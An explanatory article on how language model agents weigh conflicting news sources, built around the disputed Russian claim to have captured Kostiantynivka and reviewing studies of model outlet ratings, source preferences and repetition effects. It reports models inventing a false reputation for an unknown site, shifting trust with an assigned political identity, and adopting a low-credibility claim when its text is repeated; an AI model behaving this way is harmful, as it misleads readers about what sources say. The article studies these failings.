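# How language model agents judge the credibility of conflicting news sources

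## What is a language model doing when it judges a news source?

A language model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works in steps. It searches the web, opens some of the results, reads them and writes an answer. The pages agree on most news questions, so it hardly matters which ones the agent opens. When pages contradict each other on a contested question, the agent has to favour one version, give both or leave the matter open. Someone who reads only the answer depends entirely on how the agent handled the sources.

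A dispute from the war in Ukraine shows what judging a news source involves. On 3 July 2026 Russia's military told President Vladimir Putin that its forces had taken Kostiantynivka, a city in the Donetsk region. The next morning the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published *Минобороны рассказало о значении освобождения Константиновки* (2026), roughly "Defence ministry explains the significance of Konstantinovka's liberation". The headline attributes the explanation to the ministry but presents the liberation as fact. Later that day, according to Reuters' *Zelensky denies Russia captured key city, challenges Putin to meet him there* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky and the Ukrainian General Staff both said that Ukraine still held the city. Reuters presented this as the officials' statement, not as its own finding.

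Suppose several anonymous Telegram channels repeat the Russian version, and a user asks an agent whether Russia has captured Kostiantynivka.

### From the query to the answer

The agent starts by writing a search query, and how it spells the city's name may tilt the results. Reuters writes Kostiantynivka and CNN writes Kostyantynivka, while the English service of the Russian agency TASS uses Konstantinovka, after the Russian name. A query with the Russian form probably brings up more Russian pages, though not only those, since Nasha Niva (2026), a Belarusian outlet, used the same spelling in its report on Ukrainian soldiers who filmed themselves in the city after Putin's announcement.

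An agent's judgment also depends on when it searches. Hiru News' *Russia says its forces captured Kostiantynivka in east Ukraine* (2026), a Sri Lankan broadcaster's version of the first-day story, noted that Ukraine had made no comment. An agent that searched at that point could have found Russia's claim and no denial, and skill in weighing sources can't make up for reports that haven't been written yet.

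The search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and the agent chooses a few pages to open based on little more than the headline and the name of the outlet. The text of those pages then goes into the model's input, alongside the user's question, before the model answers. Fetching outside documents in this way is called retrieval. A page the agent didn't open has almost no further influence on the answer, however good it was.

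When the model's input contains both the RIA Novosti and Reuters stories, there is a knowledge conflict, which is a contradiction between two retrieved documents or between a document and what the model learned in training. The Kostiantynivka case involves both kinds. A model whose training ended before July 2026 will have learned, if it learned anything about who held the city, that Ukraine did. That agrees with Zelensky's denial but cannot confirm it, because the training data predates the disputed event.

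The contradiction is partly about wording. While claiming the city, Russia's military also told the press that it was mopping up remaining pockets of resistance, and The Manila Times (2026) quoted a Russian commander on "search and elimination operations against isolated soldiers". The Russian side thus conceded that Ukrainian troops were still there, and a careful reader would ask what it meant by "control". The claim is still wrong, however. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front, called it false within a day in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 4, 2026* (2026). Paton Walsh, Butenko and Tarasova-Markina (2026) also called it false in *Putin’s false claim of the capture of one Ukrainian town*, written for CNN, citing recent videos, testimony from Ukrainian troops and independent mapping. In mid-November, *Russia asks for a pause in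 the Donbas city of Kostiantynivka*, by Zoria (2026) for the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, still described the city as a Ukrainian-held ruin, with both armies fighting in the same streets.

Then the agent writes its answer. It can state that Russia captured the city on 3 July, that Russia claims the capture and Ukraine denies it, or that the claim is false. Wire services, which sell reports to other outlets, usually attribute disputed claims like this to each side. In *Russia says it captures 'about half' of Ukrainian city Kupiansk* (2025), Reuters gave the Russian claim, then the Ukrainian denial, and said it could not independently confirm either side's reports. The article doesn't settle what happened in Kupiansk, but it shows who made each claim.

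### Four judgments under one name

"Judging a source" can refer to any of four successive decisions: which source to open, whose claim to adopt, whether to name the source in the answer, and whether to add a caveat. Researchers measure each one differently, and results for one do not carry over to another.

To study what an agent chooses to open, an experimenter can offer it several items that differ only in the outlet's name and count which ones it picks. To study adoption, the experimenter must give the model both versions. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) show a model two tables about an invented person or building that disagree on one value, such as a date of birth, and ask for that value. They ask first with no sources, then with one table credited to, say, a newspaper and the other to a social media user, and record how much the probability of each answer changes.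 They run every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an option for its position alone. The content stays the same, so the change must come from the source labels. The model in this experiment never searches or writes a sentence in which it could name a source.

Researchers can tell whether a model names its source only by reading the finished answer. The same is mostly true of whether it adds a caveat, though multiple-choice experiments can roughly approximate this. Schuster and colleagues, for example, add a "Can't be answered" option in one version of their test. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, uses separate tasks for different responses to untrustworthy sources. One task gives the model a single untrustworthy document that contains the answer, and the model should decline to copy it. Another asks for a summary from sources of mixed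 quality and penalises any trace of the untrustworthy ones. A model could do well on the summary by dropping dubious material without warning the reader about it.

In the Kostiantynivka case, the four can easily diverge. One agent might open only the first-day Reuters story, which attributes the capture to Russia's military, and write "Russia has captured Kostiantynivka." It chose a good source but dropped the attribution. Another might open only TASS and write "The Russian state agency TASS reports the capture; I found no independent confirmation." It chose a poor source but gave the better answer. An audit that only counts citations of state media would rank the first answer higher.

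"Judge" has a limited meaning here. In this literature, a source preference is a measured tendency of the model's output to favour information attributed to one source over information attributed to another when the content is held equal. Schuster and colleagues explicitly decline to treat models as entities that have preferences or can introspect on their beliefs.

### Credibility by type and by reputation

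Source credibility is how believable a claim is because of who makes it, regardless of its content. *Credibility*, Rieh and Danielson's review of research across several disciplines, adopts four types that B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng proposed for judging information systems. Research on models mostly concerns two of them. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, such as that friends tell the truth and salespeople distort it. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about a particular source. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives a web example of each: an address ending in .org, and a site that has won an award from a computer magazine. The other two types are surface credibility, which comes from a first look at the design or language, and experienced credibility, which comes from dealing with a source over time. An agent that starts every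 task with no memory of earlier ones has no such experience, but it does have a credibility prior, which is how much the model trusts an outlet before reading the report.

Presumption and reputation can conflict, and with state media they often do. A defence ministry is presumed credible because it is an official body that ought to know where its own troops are, but this ministry's record is a reason to doubt it. An agent that only registers "government source" will not take that record into account.

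Many researchers measure reputation with expert outlet ratings, which are scores that human raters give to news outlets for reliability. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, compares the models' trust in outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Its ethics statement describes these ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, "not as ground truth about any outlet". Schuster and colleagues instead use newspaper circulation and follower counts, which stretches the definition of reputation, because a large readership is little evidence that anyone has found a paper accurate.

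The experiments go back to 1951, when Hovland and Weiss gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles on current controversies (*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*). Different groups read the same article with different names at the end. For example, some students read an article on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built under the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy five days earlier. Others read it under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy. Across all four topics, opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. Students learned the facts about equally well under trusted and distrusted names, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly. The main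 analysis rests on only 61 students, all from one course.

Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, a pattern that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students remembered the content but no longer thought of the source when they recalled it. An agent can lose track of the source much faster. If it condenses its pages into notes and writes only "city captured 3 July", it can't discount the claim in later steps, because the note omits the ministry that made it.

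Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment had no neutral condition, as they admitted in a footnote, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had raised agreement or *Pravda*'s had lowered it. The unattributed first question in Schuster and colleagues' experiment supplies a neutral baseline. The students in the 1951 experiment also never saw two reports that contradicted each other. The idea of using conflicting reports came from opinion polling, where for decades the Roper organisation asked Americans which medium they would believe if radio, television, magazines and newspapers gave conflicting reports of the same story. Rieh and Danielson, who recount this history, point out that the answers revealed little about why people preferred one medium.

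### Kinds of source, and where they overlap

State media are outlets whose editorial line a government controls. This excludes broadcasters such as the BBC, which are publicly funded but editorially independent. An anonymous channel is an account or feed, often on Telegram, whose operator is not publicly known. These categories can overlap with each other and with newspapers and wire services. TASS and China's Xinhua are both wire services and state media, and ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026) calls TASS the "Kremlin newswire". *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, carried the Kremlin spokesman's announcement of the capture in Latukhina's *Российские войска полностью освободили Константиновку в ДНР* (2026) ("Russian troops have fully liberated Konstantinovka in the DNR", where "DNR" is the Russian name for the occupied Donetsk region).

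The overlap also occurs within single articles. TASS's *Russian forces advancing near Poltavka, Rusinov Yar in Donbass region* (2025) relays a video that Denis Pushilin, the Russian-installed head of the region, had posted on Telegram. TASS's *Russian forces step up pressure on Ukrainian troops in Konstantinovka* (2025) is a news agency report that relies on unnamed "security forces". Telegram also carries more than rumour. CNN used mapping from analysts including DeepState, an unofficial Ukrainian group that tracks the front on Telegram. Local outlets may also carry wire copy. Reuters' *Russian defence ministry says its forces captured Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine* (2026) appeared on the site of a Philippine radio station, and its opening sentence matches the Hiru News version almost word for word.

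A finding that models trust "wire services" therefore means little unless we know whether the sample included TASS. Schuster and colleagues avoid this problem by inventing their sources, using templates such as "The {place} Herald" for newspaper names. This isolates the presumption attached to a type of source, but the results cannot show how a model judges TASS.

### What a sound judgment would look like

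Bayes' rule provides a standard for judging how well a model weighs sources. The odds that a claim is true after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Take a simplified version of the July case, with invented numbers. Before reading anything, the agent treats capture and no capture as equally likely, so the odds are 1. The state agency reports a capture with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.6 if it did not, a ratio of 1.5. The wire service, on its own authority, denies the capture with probability 0.1 if it happened and 0.8 if it did not, a ratio of 1/8. Then:

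odds after both reports = 1 × 1.5 × 1/8 = 0.1875

probability of capture = 0.1875 / 1.1875 ≈ 16%

The probability would be 60% with the state report alone and about 11% with the denial alone. Adding the unreliable state report to the denial raises the estimate from 11% to 16%, so an agent that dismissed the report as propaganda would be making a small mistake, far smaller than that of an agent that put the probability at 50%. Meduza's *Ukraine denies Moscow’s claim to have captured third village in two weeks* (2024) describes a similar case. Russia claimed to have captured the village of Tabaivka, and a Ukrainian spokesman denied it. The claim overstated a real advance, since DeepState had reported the day before that Russian forces had occupied the village, and then that Ukrainian troops had pushed them back to its outskirts.

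A state agency's report of a capture is weaker evidence the more often the agency announces captures that did not happen. Such disputes continue. In October 2026 Ukraine rejected a Russian claim to nearly 100 settlements, including the town of Dobropillia, as The Straits Times reported in *Ukraine says Russia's claimed territorial advances are 'an illusion'* (2026). If a reader concludes from the record that the agency would announce a capture with probability 0.9 whether or not it took place, the ratio falls to 1 and the report carries no information. The result also depends on the starting odds. With the original ratios, someone who first put the chance of capture at one in five would end near 4%. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two outlets err independently, so a Telegram channel that only copies the agency should add nothing.

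Nobody knows the true values for a real outlet, so a model shouldn't be expected to arrive at exactly 16%. An experimenter can still check whether the model's confidence changes in the right direction and in roughly the right proportion. Removing the denial from the model's input should make it much more confident that the capture happened, while removing the state report should make it slightly less confident.

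The real Reuters story is harder to judge than the invented one because the denial came from Zelensky and the General Staff, who had reasons to deny a loss. Suppose that Ukrainian officials would deny the capture with probability 0.6 if it had happened and 0.95 if it had not. The ratio is then about 0.63 instead of 1/8, and combined with the state report, it gives a probability of capture of about 49%. An agent that sees "Reuters" at the top of the page and attributes the denial to Reuters would instead get 16%.

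## Do models rate news outlets the way human experts do?

Language models separate well-regarded news outlets from notorious ones in much the same way human experts do. They agree with experts much less about the outlets in between and about outlets too new to have a reputation. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but the few tests of newer models don't contradict this pattern.

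### How experts rate an outlet

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 using nine criteria, including correction policies and openness about ownership. According to *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026), a score above 60 generally marks a trustworthy site. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives separate labels for political bias, factual reporting and overall credibility.

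These scores describe the outlet, not the accuracy of any one article, as *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes of NewsGuard. An outlet with a low score can still publish an accurate article. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a program that rates an outlet from its articles without seeing its name. MBFC gives Fox News low credibility, but the program rated it highly credible because the only Fox article in the dataset was factual and unbiased.

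The raters agree with each other fairly well. Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings in 2023 and found that NewsGuard and MBFC correlate at 0.81, according to Eldifrawi and colleagues. Lin's team also merged the six sets into a single score for each of 11,520 sites. According to *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), they used principal component analysis, which finds the scale that best captures what several measurements have in common. Most large studies of models use these merged scores, NewsGuard or MBFC.

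Experts don't always agree on whether a news outlet is state-controlled. In *NewsBench* (2026), Wilde, Fisher and colleagues at the evaluation company Forum AI wrote rules for labelling the sources that chatbots cite. The rules classify RT, Xinhua and Al Jazeera as state-controlled, but not the BBC or Deutsche Welle. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Experts who had not helped develop the rules scored 0.83 on the type of source (journalistic, scholarly and so on) but only 0.69 on state control. An earlier group, which labelled sources while the team was still refining the rules, had scored 0.93 on state control. The later test used only about 150 sources, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

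### Nine models and 7,523 websites

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) reports the largest of these tests. Its 2025 version covers nine models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Yang and Menczer used 7,523 sites from Lin's list, leaving out those that no longer seemed active. They gave each model only a site's web address and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site. GPT-4o gave Reuters 1.0, and every other model gave it more than 0.9.

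To compare these scores with the experts', Yang and Menczer used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two raters place the outlets. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outlets and d is the difference between an outlet's two ranks. Suppose experts rank five outlets A, B, C, D, E and a model ranks them C, B, A, E, D. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

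On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, their average correlation with the experts was also 0.50. The best model reached 0.55 and the worst 0.45. NewsGuard and MBFC agree with each other much more closely than this, although their agreement was measured slightly differently. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores, so a model could rate every outlet as far too credible and still correlate well with the experts.

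The models agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.79, than with the experts. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models were trained on much the same text and that their ratings summarize the descriptions of outlets in it. If so, asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

Among models from the same company, the larger ones more often returned −1 instead of a rating, mostly for less popular sites. That was often the better response. When the researchers read the answers for 200 randomly chosen sites, they found that smaller models more often rated sites they had misidentified or failed to identify. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Among the sites a model did rate, its agreement with the experts had no clear relation to a site's popularity.

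Newer models did not do clearly better either. The older GPT-3.5 also scored 0.50, and o1-mini, which OpenAI designed for complex reasoning, tied for last place.

Yang and Menczer then tested how assigning models a political identity changed their ratings of 2,683 sites whose US audiences had a measurable partisan lean. They subtracted the expert score from the model's score for each site, and compared the results for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. With no assigned identity, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. Adding one sentence to the instructions saying that the model identified as a Republican made all nine favour right-leaning sites. The Democratic version made every model except o1-mini favour left-leaning sites. Models given an "Independent" identity came closer to the expert scores than models given either party's identity or none. A model's credibility prior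 can therefore change with its instructions, and a chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might trust different outlets for different users.

### Do models use the same cues as people?

A model given only a web address has to rely on what it remembers about the outlet. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) instead gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable or unreliable. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.

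All six models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the outlets it called unreliable. They agreed less often on the outlets it called reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. On MBFC's three-level scale, the models were often more than 90% accurate for outlets with low or high credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the medium group unreliable. The models probably look better here than in Yang and Menczer's test largely because sorting outlets into two bins is easier than ranking thousands of them.

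The models rated outlets almost as accurately from the web address alone as from the full homepage. Gemini's F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.78 with only the address and 0.86 with the full page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79.

Loru and colleagues also compared people with an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fifty Italian speakers without expert training chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The agent followed the same steps. On the 27 Italian outlets that both could assess, the agent identified all the unreliable ones but again rejected many reliable ones. The participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and the agent rejected 77% of the outlets that participants trusted.

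Both the agent and people ranked factual accuracy first. The agent usually ranked openness about ownership among its top three criteria, while people often ranked it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. In the homepage test, models tended to explain "reliable" verdicts with terms such as "local news" and "unreliable" ones with terms such as "trump", "biden" and "conspiracy".

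The evidence does not fully support Loru and colleagues' conclusion that models replace judgment with word associations and statistical patterns, which they call "epistemia". The agent ranked its criteria before it had read any of the outlet's pages, so the ranking does not show which criteria produced the verdict. The models wrote the keywords on request as explanations, which may not match what drove their answers. Differing from these participants also doesn't show that the agent's method was bad, because the participants did poorly against NewsGuard. The agent's priorities on ownership were closer to the professionals' than the participants' were. The small gain from the homepage is better evidence, because it shows directly how much a model can do without reading anything.

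### Other languages, other countries and unknown outlets

In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, a WASSA workshop paper, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three open-weight models about 27 American and 20 German outlets, in English and in German. The language of the question made little difference. Accuracy differed significantly only for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which rated factual reporting slightly more accurately in English. That model also gave fewer valid answers in German (89.0%) than in English (93.6%).

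The models' ratings correlated strongly with MBFC's factual-reporting ratings in both countries, at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. Yang and Menczer found a correlation of only 0.50. A likely reason for the difference is that every outlet in this sample was prominent enough to appear in a public survey. The image-reading model in *Brand-as-Memory* also correlated highly with MBFC's ratings for famous brands, at 0.88, but that test covered only eight brands and had a confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.00.

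The surveys also suggest one explanation for the models' apparent left-leaning bias. MBFC's ratings of the American outlets correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in them and at −0.47 with Republicans', though the Republican figure was not statistically significant. A model that simply followed MBFC would therefore seem to side with Democrats, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues argue that this may be happening. But this can't fully explain the bias in the other studies. Yang and Menczer still found a tilt to the left after subtracting the expert ratings, and Loru and colleagues found that, among outlets NewsGuard considered reliable, models rejected right-leaning ones more often.

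Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, repeated the basic design with nine models and the country's 20 most popular outlets. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other and at 0.45 with the human raters' scores, much as in Yang and Menczer's test. The study is weak evidence, however. With 20 outlets, a correlation of 0.45 is barely distinguishable from chance. The paper calls its 32 raters experts in one place and students in another, and all the prompts were in English. The paper is also inconsistent about whether larger or smaller models refuse more often. It reports a bias towards outlets aligned with the Awami League, one of the two main parties, but this seems to depend on party labels that the models assigned, whereas the human raters considered 19 of the 20 outlets independent.

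New outlets are harder to rate because they have little or no reputation for a model to draw on. Eldifrawi and colleagues assembled 60 outlets, divided equally between MBFC's low, medium and high credibility levels. Half had appeared since the release of Llama 3.3 in December 2024. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies, sorted the 60 from memory with 56% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 59%, in a separate test on the full set of 300 outlets, where it also saw up to five articles from each.

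Smaller models sometimes invented a reputation for an outlet. When asked about gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC rates low, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a Californian charity that helped poor families and had a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. Eldifrawi and colleagues judged this account false. Llama 3.3 rated the same site low because it could find no information about it. That label matches MBFC's, but the reason is poor, since an unknown site may simply be new.

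Their own program, which judges articles one by one for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, reached 92% on the 60 outlets. It had an advantage over GPT-5.5 because its final step had learned MBFC's cutoffs between ratings from the labels for the other 240 outlets. Nobody seems to have repeated Yang and Menczer's full test on the models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much the newest ones have improved at rating well-known and middling outlets.

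### What agreement with experts can show

A model could match MBFC because it has read MBFC's ratings, because it has absorbed the outlet's reputation from many texts, or because it can assess journalism. The correlation would look the same in all three cases. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of rating organisations. GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC 88 times, and 1.8% of its explanations named at least one of the study's data sources. Llama named one in 0.04% of its explanations, and Mixtral never did. They took this as a sign that two of the three models had seen the ratings in training. The mentions show that those models had come across the raters, but not that they had memorised individual scores. Mixtral may have seen the ratings too, and it had the highest correlation of the three on American outlets. Outlets that had no rating when the model was trained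 offer a better test, and the 56% for GPT-5.5 on a set that includes many recent outlets suggests that much of the agreement comes from memory.

The experts' ratings may also be wrong. Loru and colleagues drew their main sample from outlets based in five English-speaking countries. MBFC built its political scale mainly for the United States, and Wenzel Neves and colleagues warn that it may fit Germany's multiparty system badly. Researchers who rely on the ratings defend them by pointing out that MBFC publishes its method and that separate raters reach similar results. This is good evidence that the ratings don't just reflect one rater's eccentric views, but weaker evidence that they are free of a shared viewpoint, since raters who apply similar standards from the same country would agree even if those standards suited Bangladeshi newspapers poorly. Deciding whose ratings to use is partly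 a political choice that correlations between ratings cannot settle.

Models do better when given an explicit standard. Wilde and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their written rules, adjusted the instructions against earlier expert labels, and then compared its output with the experts' final decisions on new sources. It scored an F1 of 0.95 for identifying state control and 0.75 for sorting sources into six types. A recent model can therefore recognise Xinhua as state-controlled when asked, but this may not predict whether it gives Xinhua's report less weight than a rival account.

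## Which source does a model believe when two contradict each other?

When two records contradict each other and there is little else to go on, most language models tend to favour a government agency over a newspaper, and a newspaper over a private person or a social media account. This preference reverses if the less trusted source's text appears twice. Both findings come from Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the most tightly controlled on this question. It used invented sources and tested models from 2024 and 2025, which answered without reasoning first. Some newer models are less swayed by repetition. Tests with real state agencies or Telegram channels are very rare.

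### How the experiment works

Schuster and colleagues took 373 invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities, each with a table of facts. They changed one fact at a time, which gave them 7,440 pairs of tables that disagree on a single point. In one pair, a small business owner named Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 according to one table and 14 August 1987 according to the other. Kim doesn't exist, so a model can't have learned the answer in training. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, which suggests the altered facts were about as plausible as the originals.

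The sources are also fictional. A government agency might be the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, and a social media user might be @GrantedMortal7505. Private individuals have common American first names and surnames. As a check, the researchers asked each model to sort a sample of these names by source type, and every model sorted at least 98% correctly.

The thirteen models come from four families (Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2). They range from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. All are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Researchers can therefore see the probability a model assigns to each answer and detect shifts too small to change the answer.

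Each prompt ends with a question and two options, A and B, whose probabilities the researchers rescale to add up to 1. The measure of source preference is then a simple difference:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that table A gives Kim's birth year as 1986 and table B gives it as 1987. With no sources named, the model assigns A a probability of 0.60, perhaps only because A comes first. When the experimenter credits A to the civil registry and B to a social media user, the probability of A rises to 0.72. The source preference is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 points in favour of the registry. The experimenter then swaps the order of the tables and repeats the test. The registry's answer now has a probability of 0.40 without sources and 0.48 with them, a preference of 8 points. The average over both orders is 10 points.

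In the swapped order, this imaginary model still picks the social media user's date, because 0.48 is less than half. A source preference raises the probability of one source's answer, but not always enough to decide the choice. Models that more strongly favoured one table for its position alone tended to have weaker source preferences, so Schuster and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative.

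### Institutions come first

Every model gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked "No source available", even when the source was a random username. When different types of source contradicted each other, 11 of the 13 models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. No model had circular preferences, such as favoring government over newspaper, newspaper over person, and person over government. The models' rankings also closely agreed, with a Kendall's W of 0.74, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

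Schuster and colleagues combined the models' rankings into one by treating each model as a voter in a single transferable vote election. Government came first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users in no clear order. This overall ranking stayed the same when they relabelled the answers, reworded the instructions or removed the instructions' mention of sources. Individual models' rankings were less stable, and with the reworded instructions only nine models still put government and newspapers in the top two places.

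The ranking doesn't show how strongly models prefer one source to another, and the preference can be slight. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government table over an unsourced one by 29.6 points, but over a social media user's table by only 3.4. For that model, having any source mattered much more than having an official one.

The models also preferred sources with larger audiences. All thirteen leaned towards a newspaper with a circulation between 25,000 and 600,000 over one with 5,000 or less, and towards an account with at least 1,000 followers over one with fewer than 100. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", so the models were responding to audience size and not just to a larger number.

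Personal traits had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women and older people, as well as newspapers from the same place as the person or building they were asked about. The studies of people that Schuster and colleagues cite found that people considered men more credible than women, so the models don't simply copy human habits here. Usernames that looked like real names had no consistent effect, although Twitter users in an earlier study trusted them more.

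When two equally plausible tables conflict and neither names a source, the sensible reply is that the question can't be answered. When Schuster and colleagues added that option, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%. The other six were mostly larger models, and only Qwen2.5 14B and 32B ever gave it more than 50%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models, but it raised abstention from 46.2% to 55.9% in the 14B model and lowered it from 59.4% to 45.8% in the 32B model. With the option added, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order as before. An agent that behaved like this with news would often state one side's version of a dispute when it had no good reason to choose.

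### Stated preferences and actual ones

A researcher can also ask a model directly which of two sources is more credible, roughly as the rating studies by Yang and Menczer and by Prama and Islam did. Schuster and colleagues checked whether the answers match what models do with conflicting tables. They put 15 contrasts, such as newspaper against private person or old against young, to all thirteen models, for 195 comparisons.

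In 139 of these, the stated preference matched the behaviour in direction but was significantly stronger. In another 38, the preference reversed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were the only models that favoured young people's tables over old people's, yet when asked they rated the older person as more credible. The models also agreed with each other more when asked directly (0.77, up from 0.59). One plausible explanation is that a direct question elicits the conventional answer, which is common in the training data, while the conflicting tables elicit preferences that follow convention less closely.

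This is a reason for caution about every result in which models rate outlets. A model that rates Reuters 1.0 and a propaganda site 0.1 may treat them far more equally when its input contains conflicting reports from both.

The gap between knowing which source is more reliable and using that knowledge persists in newer models, and in some it is very large. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested thirteen models on invented scenarios in which two observers contradict each other. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate prompts, the models had to identify the observer with the better record and decide which version to support. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how far the choices moved. The choices would shift by 100 percentage points if a model always sided with the better record,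 and not at all if it ignored the records.

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choice after the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |

All six models could identify the more reliable observer, but that ability was almost no guide to whether the record affected their choices. The failures weren't caused by misidentifying the better record either. For GPT-5.4, the shift was still 6.3 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which the model had identified that record correctly. GPT-6 Sol's result shows that a recent model can follow a track record perfectly, at least when the prompt states the record explicitly, which news pages almost never do.

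Asking a model afterwards which source swayed it doesn't reveal much. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of web documents on contested questions and asked which document would change its answer most if removed. Naphade then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model named the right document for 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would have been right about 11% of the time.

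### Two copies beat a better source

Next, Schuster and colleagues tested the highest-ranked source against the lowest-ranked. A government table gave one value and social media users gave another, and the researchers varied how the social media side appeared. They measured how much the source preference changed from a baseline with one table from each source.

| Social media side | Accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift (points) |
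|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

When two accounts each had a table, all thirteen models switched to the social media version. The other two arrangements suggest that the models weren't following majority rule, which would be a defensible way to settle a dispute between independent witnesses. When the two accounts shared a table, the shift fell from 33.90 to 6.17 points and the models kept their preference for the government, even though the number of sources hadn't changed. Showing a single account twice moved the models by 30.04 points, nearly as much as two accounts with separate tables, even though the repetition added neither a witness nor a fact.

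So repeating the text influenced the models much more than adding a second name did. If the models overlooked the second username when both were in a single heading, that might explain the small effect of the shared table, but it can't explain why they gave the same account so much more weight when its table appeared twice.

Most models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available" when each appeared once, but they reversed that preference when the unsourced table was repeated. Repetition had its largest effect when neither table had a source, so the source labels still had some influence, though much less than repetition. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but didn't restore the original order of preference in most of them.

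Gemma 3 4B preferred government sources over social media by 3.4 points, but repetition shifted that preference by 33.2 points. An agent that weighed sources this way would depend less on their quality than on how many near-identical pages its search happened to return.

### Repetition in people and in other tests

People are also more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported in 1977. According to *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, a later meta-analysis of 61 studies found an effect of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), which is medium-sized by convention. The effect occurs even with statements that people know to be false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

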